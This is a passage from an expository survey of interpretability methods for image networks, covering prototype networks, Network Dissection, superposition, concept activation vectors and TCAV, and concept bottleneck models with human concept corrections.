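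A user who learns that texture matters still doesn't know which texture. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show several patches for each prototype instead of one, so that a user can look for what they share. Each prototype is a ball in the vector space, with a centre and a radius. All patches inside the ball get the same similarity score, so any training patch inside it illustrates the prototype equally well. This also removes the need to replace prototypes with training patches. Two extra loss terms keep the balls small while encouraging several patches to fall inside, and the network discards any ball that ends up empty. Accuracy stays close to that of the original networks. Seeing seven blue patches instead of one makes it more likely that the prototype represents blue, but if all seven show a wing, it could also represent blue wings.

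### Fewer and purer prototypes

Other designs try to make the prototypes easier to read. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes from different species, ProtoPool uses a common pool of prototypes for all species, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. PIP-Net, from 2023, has no stored vectors. It treats each channel of the last feature map as a prototype, and the channels compete at every location so that each patch belongs mostly to one of them. Training rewards the network for assigning matching patches in two altered versions of the same photograph to the same channel. The final-layer weights cannot be negative, and training pushes most of them to zero. If no prototype matches, every score stays near zero and the network can abstain.

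A PIP-Net prototype is a channel in the network, illustrated with the training patches that activate it most. It is much like an ordinary filter that someone names by looking at the images that activate it most. The network never compares anything with these patches.

Purity measures whether a prototype's top patches show the same body part. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, collect these results for CUB, all for networks of the ResNet family:

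| Network | Accuracy | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 0.44 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 0.13 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 0.63 |

The most accurate network does not have the highest purity. PIP-Net's purity rises to 0.92 when it is built on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so the choice of underlying network affects purity more than most of the differences between designs do.

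Even in PIP-Net, some prototypes mix two things, such as heads and wings. Michalski and colleagues let a user split such a prototype by sorting its patches into two groups. The software then copies the prototype's channel and briefly trains each copy to match one group, keeping everything else fixed. Clustering the patches helps identify which prototypes to split. Splitting the ten most mixed prototypes on CUB raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without lowering accuracy, and users rated 88.3% of the results as more consistent than before. On a set of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. Splitting produces a new model, so the new prototypes do not explain the original model's predictions.

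Elhadri and colleagues describe other systems in which users delete prototypes that show the background. They warn that such feedback can reduce accuracy when the features that work best do not match human intuition.

### The 2025 benchmark

Most of these papers measure different things, and Elhadri and colleagues found no agreement on how to judge a prototype explanation. Schlinge and colleagues therefore ran ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net through 22 metrics, 13 of them new, on birds, cars and two sets of animal photographs. The metrics ask five things:

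- whether the highlighted region contains everything that the match depends on
- whether matches stay put when the whole photograph changes slightly, for instance in brightness, blur or compression (stability)
- whether different prototypes respond to different parts
- whether a prototype falls on the bird, and on the same part each time (localisation and consistency)
- how many prototypes the network uses

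PIP-Net did best overall. On CUB, the networks compared as follows, where an active prototype is one whose similarity is more than a tenth of the photograph's highest:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

ProtoPNet has 1,348 active prototypes, but a reader checking how it classifies one species has to examine only about 14. Over 99% of the network's final weights are zero, so the other prototypes don't affect that species.

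ProtoPNet's prototypes tended to respond in the same places and have similar vectors, which suggests that they encode general colours and shapes more than distinct parts. PIP-Net's prototypes were much better separated. They were also more stable, partly because PIP-Net's training rewards giving the same answer for altered versions of a photograph.

Chen and colleagues suggested automatically removing prototypes that match the background. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and the rest overlapped the background about as much as before. Accuracy fell by one point, which they took as a sign that the removed prototypes mattered. The drop was smaller than the variation between training runs, so it could be due to chance.

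They also report low consistency for all three networks and conclude that a prototype usually covers several parts. The consistency score is weak evidence for this conclusion because it averages a prototype's coverage over all the annotated parts, of which CUB has 15. A prototype that always landed on the tail and nowhere else would be perfectly consistent but would score only 1/15, or about 7%. The purity figures and the mismatched patches in their example pictures are better evidence for this conclusion.

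All three networks were also 5 to 10 points less accurate than in their original papers. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter prototype vectors in two of them and a coarser grid in PIP-Net (7 by 7 instead of 28 by 28). The coarser grid could also hurt PIP-Net's localisation, so its true lead may be larger.

### ImageNet and medical images

A network with ten prototypes per class would need 10,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An earlier method, InfoDisent, avoids needing so many by treating the channels of an already trained network as shared prototypes, but its predictions depend on hundreds of them. For one photograph, all 768 prototypes contributed, and the top four accounted for only 30% of the predicted class's score.

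*SIDE* (Dubovik, Struski and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of prototypes used in each prediction. It expands the channels into a larger set of candidate prototypes, keeps only the strongest connections to each class, and retrains what is left. It also scores each class independently, so several similar snake classes can all score highly, or no class can. On ImageNet, SIDE used fewer than nine prototypes per prediction on average and was more accurate than InfoDisent with the same underlying network. On birds, dogs and cars, its accuracy was within 0.7 points of InfoDisent's.

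These few prototypes determine the whole score, which is an improvement over showing the top four of 768. Their meaning is less certain, since one of the prototypes for "picket fence" responds to both thick pillars and mushroom stems. The ImageNet test used a transformer as the underlying network, which mixes information between distant positions, so here too the box may be in the wrong place.

Mistakes matter more in medical imaging, and prototype networks face practical problems there. Elhadri and colleagues note that most are designed for images of 224 by 224 pixels, while a mammogram has millions of pixels and a tissue slide can have billions. Many prototypes learned from medical images are also irrelevant to the diagnosis, but these can still reveal shortcuts the network has learned. For example, a PIP-Net trained to recognise malignant skin lesions learned a prototype for coloured patches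 that appeared only in photographs of benign ones. Anyone looking at the prototypes could see the patches, unlike the compression artefacts in the bird experiment.

Researchers rarely test whether prototype-based explanations in medical imaging are faithful. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging, over four fifths of them published since the start of 2024. Many use prototypes for purposes other than explanation, such as learning from few labelled images. Of the 101 studies they analysed in detail, 26 use image parts or past cases to explain a model's output, and four of those test whether the explanations are faithful.

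## How are human concepts found inside a network that is already trained?

Prototype networks, part filters and concept whitening all require building or retraining a network to make it explainable. Most networks aren't trained this way, so researchers look for concepts in their activations. They started with single units and later moved to directions across many units.

### Matching a unit to a labelled concept

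Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found a way to name units without asking a person to look at each one. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels are masks that mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The method has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
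2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to match the masks, and call every pixel above the threshold active.
4. Compare the active pixels $M$ with the concept's pixels $L$, adding up over the images.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of shared pixels divided by the number in either set:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

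If a unit has 1,000 active pixels, the concept "lamp" covers 1,500 and the two share 300, the union is $1000 + 1500 - 300 = 2200$ and the score is $300/2200 = 0.136$. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its score is above 0.04, and they name it after its best-matching concept. This unit would pass even with only 97 shared pixels, when over 90% of its active pixels would lie outside any lamp.

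A low cut-off is partly unavoidable because a unit is active at only 0.5% of positions. If sky filled 10% of all pixels, a unit that responded only to sky would score at most about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

They also asked online raters whether each label described the image patches that activated a unit most. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, mostly because Broden has few words for simple patterns and the method can only use labels from Broden. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that people called a window detector but the method labelled "chequered".

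### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Earlier work had suggested that they are not, which would make naming single units rather arbitrary.

Suppose one unit responds to lamps and another to beds. Rotating the activation space by 45 degrees replaces them with one unit that responds to both lamps and beds and another that responds positively to beds and negatively to lamps. The rotation loses no information, and every prediction stays the same if the next layer first undoes it.

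Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of distinct concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated network makes identical predictions, so accuracy does not measure how well individual units match human concepts.

The experiment is good evidence that training aligns some concepts with individual units. This is probably because the network sets each unit's negative values to zero separately, which makes the units' axes different from all other directions. But random directions are a weak comparison, and other directions could still match concepts better than units do.

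### Concepts spread over several filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for such directions. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter and used the weighted sum to predict which pixels show the concept:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

Here $A_k$ is filter $k$'s feature map, $T_k$ is its threshold from Network Dissection, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. A second task was to predict from average activations whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image.

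In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts when marking pixels and 88.1% when classifying images. This is largely to be expected, because a single filter is a combination in which all other weights are zero. The combination can do worse only if training goes wrong, and in classification most of the cases where it did worse involved concepts with 20 or fewer example images.

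For networks trained on labelled images, combining filters raised the overlap scores by a factor of two to four. Performance in marking pixels peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification performance stopped improving by about 50 of the 256 filters for most kinds of concept.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that the best single filter for "dog" missed the dog in many photographs because its activation never reached the threshold. Someone who looked only at the filter's top images would not notice this. Concepts also shared filters. One filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so "animal torso" might be a better name for it than "sheep detector".

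### More features than units

Unlike that filter, some units respond to things with no obvious common theme. A well-known unit in the image network InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years the leading explanation for such polysemantic units was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

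Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad v_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

When only the first feature is present, the activations are $(1,0)$. Reading along $v_1$ gives 1, and reading along the other two gives −0.5, which the next layer sets to zero. All three features can therefore be read from just two units. When the first two are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three are present they cancel completely. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. With superposition, most units respond to several features, so a person who studies one unit at a time will find a mixture.

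Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues. In the rotated AlexNet, for example, the new units respond to both lamps and beds, but the layer has no more features than before, and rotating it back separates the two.

Whether superposition explains real networks is now disputed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who helped find the original examples and now works at the AI company Goodfire, instead blames the network's architecture and weak tools. After retraining the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of last-layer units easy to interpret. Many units that seem to mix concepts may have started with one concept and expanded from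 it. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Other studies from late 2026 partly agree. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, found that most neurons in one language model have a single role or one dominant role, though some are polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. For example, one neuron responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026)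 reports that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate the concepts supposedly mixed together in neurons.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the share of neurons with "one main job" depends on what counts as one job. Readable neurons may also be too numerous to help. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons 23 language models need per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. I think the evidence shows that units are more readable than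 most researchers believed, but it does not rule out superposition.

### Concept activation vectors

Network Dissection and Net2Vec need images with labelled pixels, whereas the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) needs only a folder of examples. To define "striped", a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The network turns both sets into activations at a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to tell them apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

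The vector can reveal what the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues used a CAV for "CEO" to sort photographs of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes.

A CAV records where the concept lies, but not whether the network uses it. For that, Kim and colleagues developed Testing with CAVs (TCAV). Let $f(x)$ be the activations for photograph $x$, let $h_k$ be the rest of the network up to the score for class $k$, and let $v$ be the CAV with length 1. The directional derivative measures how fast the class score rises when the activations move slightly towards the concept:

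$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

If the gradient is $(3, -1)$ and the CAV is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the derivative is $2.4 - 0.6 = 1.8$, so a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score for the class is the fraction of its photographs with a positive derivative:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

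If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative for "striped", the score is 0.9.

A linear classifier will also produce a CAV for a meaningless set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction has no consistent effect. This test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet. Later users often compare the scores directly with those of CAVs trained on random photographs.

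On two widely used networks, TCAV scores linked red with fire engines, stripes with zebras, and "female" with aprons. The scores also helped explain errors in a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2), and a sign of grade 2 had a fairly high score for grade 1. In an experiment with captions added to photographs, the scores tracked what the network relied on.

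### What the score leaves out

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative. Take ten zebra photographs and two concepts:

| Concept | Derivatives | TCAV score | Average derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| striped | +0.01 on nine, −0.01 on one | 0.9 | 0.008 |
| grass | +5 on six, −1 on four | 0.6 | 2.6 |

"Striped" has the higher score although its average effect is over 300 times smaller. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that includes magnitude.

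The significance test doesn't fix this, because it measures consistency. If scores vary by about 0.1 from run to run, 500 runs are enough to make an average of 0.52 highly significant.

The score is especially crude near the end of a network. In many image networks the last step multiplies the activations by fixed weights, so the gradient is the same for every photograph. Every derivative then has the same sign, so each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, however weak the effect.

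### Finding concepts without a list

TCAV users can test only the concepts they think of. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues introduced ACE in 2019 to find candidate concepts automatically. It cuts the photographs of a class into segments of several sizes, enlarges each segment to the size of a normal input, and clusters the segments by their activations. After discarding outliers, it computes a TCAV score for each cluster. For photographs of basketball, ACE found that the players' jerseys, which few people would have thought to test, mattered more than the ball. However, an enlarged piece of jersey on a blank background is an unusual input, so its activations may differ from those of a jersey in a whole photograph.

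Clustering also puts each segment in exactly one group. CRAFT, a method from 2022, lets a patch contain several concepts in different amounts. It collects the activations of many image patches in a matrix $A$ and approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

$$A \approx U W$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept one patch contains. For example, a patch might contain 0.7 of a concept that looks like "dog's ear" and 0.3 of one that looks like "grass". To measure importance, CRAFT randomly reduces the amounts in $U$, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and calculates how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept. Unlike TCAV, this measure takes magnitude into account. But it is computed from the rebuilt activations, so it misses anything the network uses that $UW$ doesn't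 reproduce. If a concept seems to mix two things, CRAFT can split it by repeating the factorization in an earlier layer.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues proposed a way in 2020 to check how much a set of concepts leaves out. They keep only a photograph's concept scores, train a small function $g$ to turn them back into activations, and let the rest of the network classify the result. Completeness compares the accuracy with the original network's, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing:

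$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

If a network identifies 80% of CUB photographs correctly, and 60% can be identified from its concept scores alone, completeness is $(60 - 0.5)/(80 - 0.5) = 0.75$. Yeh and colleagues then divide this score among the concepts using the same game theory rule as SHAP.

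A complete set of concepts can still be hard for people to interpret. Under some assumptions, a version of the completeness score is highest for the directions along which the activations vary most, and these often mean nothing to a person. Yeh and colleagues therefore added training terms that favour concepts whose examples look similar. Completeness also depends on how flexible $g$ is, since a powerful function can recover labels by combining concept scores in ways the original network never would.

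### Readable but unused

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations. An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept.

A probe may learn a concept on its own rather than detect one the network has already learned. With 30 striped photographs, 30 random ones and a layer of 512 activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, and could do the same with shuffled labels. Accuracy on the training photographs is therefore no evidence that the network has learned the concept. Accuracy on new photographs is better evidence, but it can also mislead.

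Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this problem in 2019. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words, and subtracted the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one. The same idea would suit CUB, where every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. Suppose a probe detects "red wing" in new photographs with 92% accuracy. We could give each species a random yes or no and train a second probe of the same kind on those labels. If the second probe reached 88%, the original might mostly be recognising species and remembering which ones have red wings.

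Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present. In Chen and colleagues' skin-lesion network, for example, the axis for "age under 20" hardly mattered to the predictions.

Removal experiments test use more directly. For a concept direction $v$ of length 1, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along it and run the rest of the network:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

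A new probe can often still detect the concept after one removal, so the experimenter repeats the step until no linear probe succeeds. In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg did this with a language model and compared the damage with the damage from removing random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property changed the model's predictions.

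Removing one concept can weaken related ones. If the directions for "red" and "cardinal" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing "red" shortens the "cardinal" direction by 40%. A drop in accuracy could then come from the loss of either concept. As with Hooker and colleagues' deleted pixels, the later layers may also receive activations unlike any that occurred in training.

Although TCAV uses the network's own gradient, it can still count a concept as an influence when the concept can be read from the activations but isn't used by the network. This can happen because the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose stripes raise only filter 1, while bright light raises filters 1 and 2 equally. The best stripe detector subtracts filter 2 from filter 1 to cancel out the light, so the CAV is about $(0.71, -0.71)$. If the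 class score has gradient $(0, -2)$, the derivative along the CAV is +1.4, and TCAV counts stripes as a positive influence even though they change only filter 1, which has no effect on the score.

According to Wenkmann and Garreau's *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), Pahde and colleagues developed pattern-based CAVs to avoid this kind of error by finding the direction that best tracks how strongly a concept is present. In their own experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau got very similar directions from the various ways of computing a CAV, so the error may often be small in practice.

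### Layers, related concepts and positions

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) identified three properties that can make TCAV scores misleading. They used ImageNet photographs and also Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes in which they controlled how concepts related to classes.

The meaning of a CAV can change from layer to layer. Two CAVs are consistent if adding one in an early layer has the same effect as adding the other in a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this can hold for every input only if the layers in between have a special form, which real networks are unlikely to have. A concept's scores can therefore conflict between layers. For solid red squares in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, even though linear classifiers could identify shapes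 with over 93% accuracy in both.

Such complete conflict was uncommon. Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement from 0, when the layers split evenly, to 1, when they all pointed the same way. The average was 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. But 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less, which for four layers means that they did not all point the same way.

A CAV can also be entangled, meaning that it represents several concepts. In one version of Elements, every red shape was a triangle, though triangles could have other colours. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave high scores to "striped", "triangle" and "red". Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading because the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably did not use colour.

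That argument is weak because, when every red shape is a triangle, a network that treats red as extra evidence for a triangle will also make no mistakes. The high score could therefore reflect either an entangled vector or a network that uses colour. Testing the network on a red striped square would show which explanation is right, just as a scarlet tanager helps to separate "red" from "cardinal".

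The directions for different colours also tended to point away from each other, so the CAV for "red" partly means "not blue" and "not green".

Finally, a CAV can depend on where the concept appears. Convolutional layers preserve information about position, so if all the striped examples have stripes on the left, the CAV will represent "stripes on the left". This can be useful. In a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left of an image, the CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, while the CAV for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors.

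Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping which positions contribute to the vector. They also tested CAVs on a melanoma-detection network. With random photographs as the negative examples, linear classifiers identified medical concepts such as irregular streaks with only 50% to 65% accuracy, where 50% is chance. Using lesions without the feature as negatives raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. The classifiers identified possible distractions, such as rulers and dark corners, with 80% to 90% accuracy. A user who computed TCAV scores without checking these accuracies would be testing some directions that barely represent their concepts.

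### How much depends on the random photographs

Wenkmann and Garreau studied a simpler source of error, the random examples that every CAV needs. Drawing a different batch of them could change a TCAV score from 0.7 to 0.5. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Experiments with images, text, tables and image-and-text models matched this result.

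The TCAV score itself often did not stabilize. Suppose 60 of 100 zebra photographs have clearly positive derivatives and the other 40 have derivatives near zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the signs of those 40, and if they flip together, the score jumps between 0.6 and 1.0. *α-TCAV* (2026) also traces the problem to counting each photograph as 0 or 1.

Averaging over runs helps because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. To get a stable TCAV score from 2,000 random photographs, Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting them into many small runs. For a stable vector, they advise using as many as possible at once and subtracting the average random activation from the average concept activation. Computing the vector this way is about 46 times faster than training a classifier, but Zhou and Gerych found that an average over airplane photographs also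 picks up the sky.

Adding more random photographs does not correct a poor choice of source. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a CAV can depend strongly on the source of the non-concept examples, which users tend to choose rather arbitrarily, and that an attacker can exploit this dependence. An attacker can also alter the concept examples. In a test from *GCAV* (2025), small changes to the example images for "dotted" raised the concept's TCAV score for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96 in one layer of GoogLeNet, with no change to the network. The attack raised ordinary TCAV scores by an average of 62% across layers. With *GCAV*'s own method, which combines the CAVs from several layers into one, the rise was 43%.

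## How do concept bottleneck models work, and what happens when a person corrects a concept?

Searching a trained network for a concept can fail in two ways: the network may not represent the concept clearly, or it may represent it without using it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead chose the concepts before training and made the label depend on nothing else. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has an encoder $g$, which turns the input $x$ into concept values $\hat c$, and a predictor $f$, which turns those values into a label:

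$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

For a knee x-ray, the encoder might estimate how narrow the joint space is and how large the bone spurs are, and the predictor would grade the arthritis from those estimates. A developer can turn almost any network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for differences between each unit's value and a person's label for that concept. Once trained, the model needs no concept labels.

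Lampert and colleagues' animal classifier and Kumar and colleagues' face classifier already had this structure in 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether a modern CBM could match the accuracy of those networks, and whether a person could improve its predictions by correcting its concepts.

### Three training schemes

Each training example has an input $x_i$, concept labels $c_i$ and a label $y_i$. $L_C$ penalises wrong concept values and $L_Y$ penalises wrong labels. Independent training fits the two parts separately, and the predictor learns from the true concepts:

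$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$$

Sequential training fits the same encoder first, then trains the predictor on the encoder's output, $\hat c_i = \hat g(x_i)$:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat c_i), y_i)$$

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \big[L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x_i), c_i)\big]$$

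In independent and sequential training, the encoder learns only to match the concept labels. A sequentially trained predictor can compensate for the encoder's frequent errors. If the encoder often mistakes orange for red, the predictor can learn to treat the two alike. In joint training, errors in the final prediction also change the encoder, so the value for "bone spur" can move away from its concept label if that improves the predicted grade. The weight $\lambda$ limits this movement, and when it is close to zero, the model is an ordinary network whose units need not match their names. Even with a larger weight, the concept values can carry extra information about the final label, a problem called leakage.

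None of the three training schemes has become standard. Knab and colleagues found that joint and sequential training were both common in the papers they surveyed. The papers are otherwise fairly uniform. More than 80% deal only with images, and most use a linear predictor and continuous concept values.

### X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on 36,369 knee x-rays and the CUB bird photographs. The x-ray models used 10 concepts to predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, and the bird models used the usual 112 species-level concepts. Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of an error, in grades for the label and on a standardised scale for the concepts.

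| Model | X-ray grade, RMSE | X-ray concepts, RMSE | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two models' error rates were over six points higher.

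The x-ray task suits a bottleneck unusually well because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. The concept labels may also help because they already contain some information about the diagnosis. Radiologists recorded most of the concepts only for patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the dataset's users set them to zero for everyone else.

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which all the relationships are linear. They compared how far an independent CBM and a standard model exceed the unavoidable error. Suppose there are $k$ concepts and $d$ input values, and the noise variance of the concepts is $r$ times that of the label. With enough data, the CBM's excess error divided by the standard model's is at most

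$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, and a concept noise variance one tenth of the label's, the ratio is $0.11/1.1 = 0.1$. A bottleneck therefore helps most when the input is complicated, the label is noisy, and the concepts are few and cleanly labelled.

The concept errors for the standard network come from linear probes, which made almost three times as many errors on the birds as the CBMs did. Most concepts are absent from most birds, so the F1 score, which combines missed concepts and false alarms, is more informative than the error rate. It was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the CBMs. A probe on a SENN did no better on the x-rays, with an error of 0.676. These results are good evidence that people who know which concepts they need should train the network to predict them, although a nonlinear probe might have done better.

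Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted the concepts alongside the species. It had the lowest species error of all, 16.2%. But it does not use its concept predictions to predict the species, so changing "red wing" to "black wing" would not change the predicted species.

### New backgrounds for the birds

A bird classifier may learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. To test for this, Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. Each species had its own type of scene during training, such as a forest path for the black-billed cuckoo. They then shuffled the scenes for the test, so the cuckoo might appear in a coffee shop.

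The standard network misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential one. The CBMs probably did better because many species share each concept. If black wings appear against twenty types of scene in training, no single background is a reliable sign of black wings.

The protection was only partial. Concept errors were about twice as high as on ordinary photographs, so the encoders had also learned something from the backgrounds. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and test. Concept labels aren't the only remedy, since Q-SENN also beat an ordinary network on a similar test without using any.

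### Correcting a concept

Suppose a radiologist sees that what the encoder scored as a bone spur is only a flaw in the image. The correction, which the field calls an intervention, takes four steps:

1. The encoder computes all the concept values.
2. The radiologist finds the wrong value.
3. The radiologist replaces it with the true value and leaves the others alone.
4. The predictor computes the grade again from the edited list.

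Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by copying true values from the dataset. For the x-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a CBM together might outperform either alone, but say that careful studies with people would be needed to show this.

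Correcting a concept takes an extra step in the sequential and joint bird models because they pass logits to the predictor. Logits are unbounded scores that a sigmoid function turns into probabilities. A logit of 0 means 50%, and certainty would require an infinite logit, so a person can't simply enter "yes". Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

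Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that this trick can move a value the wrong way. If the 95th percentile for "red wing" is a logit of 2 (88%) and the encoder has already given a photograph a logit of 3 (95%), then confirming the red wing lowers the value. Rare concepts are also a problem. The rarest of the 112 concepts belong to 10 of the 200 species (5%), so the 95th percentile lies near the border between birds that have the concept and birds that don't.

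### Why independent training responds best

On both datasets, the independently trained models improved most when all the concepts were corrected. Suppose an encoder outputs 0.6 for birds with a red crest and 0.4 for birds without one. A sequentially trained predictor has to magnify this small gap. It might add $10(\hat c - 0.5)$ to the score for "cardinal", which is +1 or −1 in training. If a person corrects the value to 1, the contribution jumps to +5 and can outweigh everything else in the score. An independently trained predictor learned from zeros and ones, so a corrected value is a normal input for it. Before any correction, it is at a disadvantage because it receives values like 0.6, which were not in its training data.

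Joint training can make corrections useless. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the x-rays, favouring accurate grades over accurate concepts, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. On the birds, the joint model was the most accurate CBM before any correction, but corrections did not improve it. Corrections did help when its predictor received probabilities instead of logits, but this change raised the model's initial error from 19.9% to 22.4%. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that is more accurate on its own and one that improves when a person corrects its concepts.

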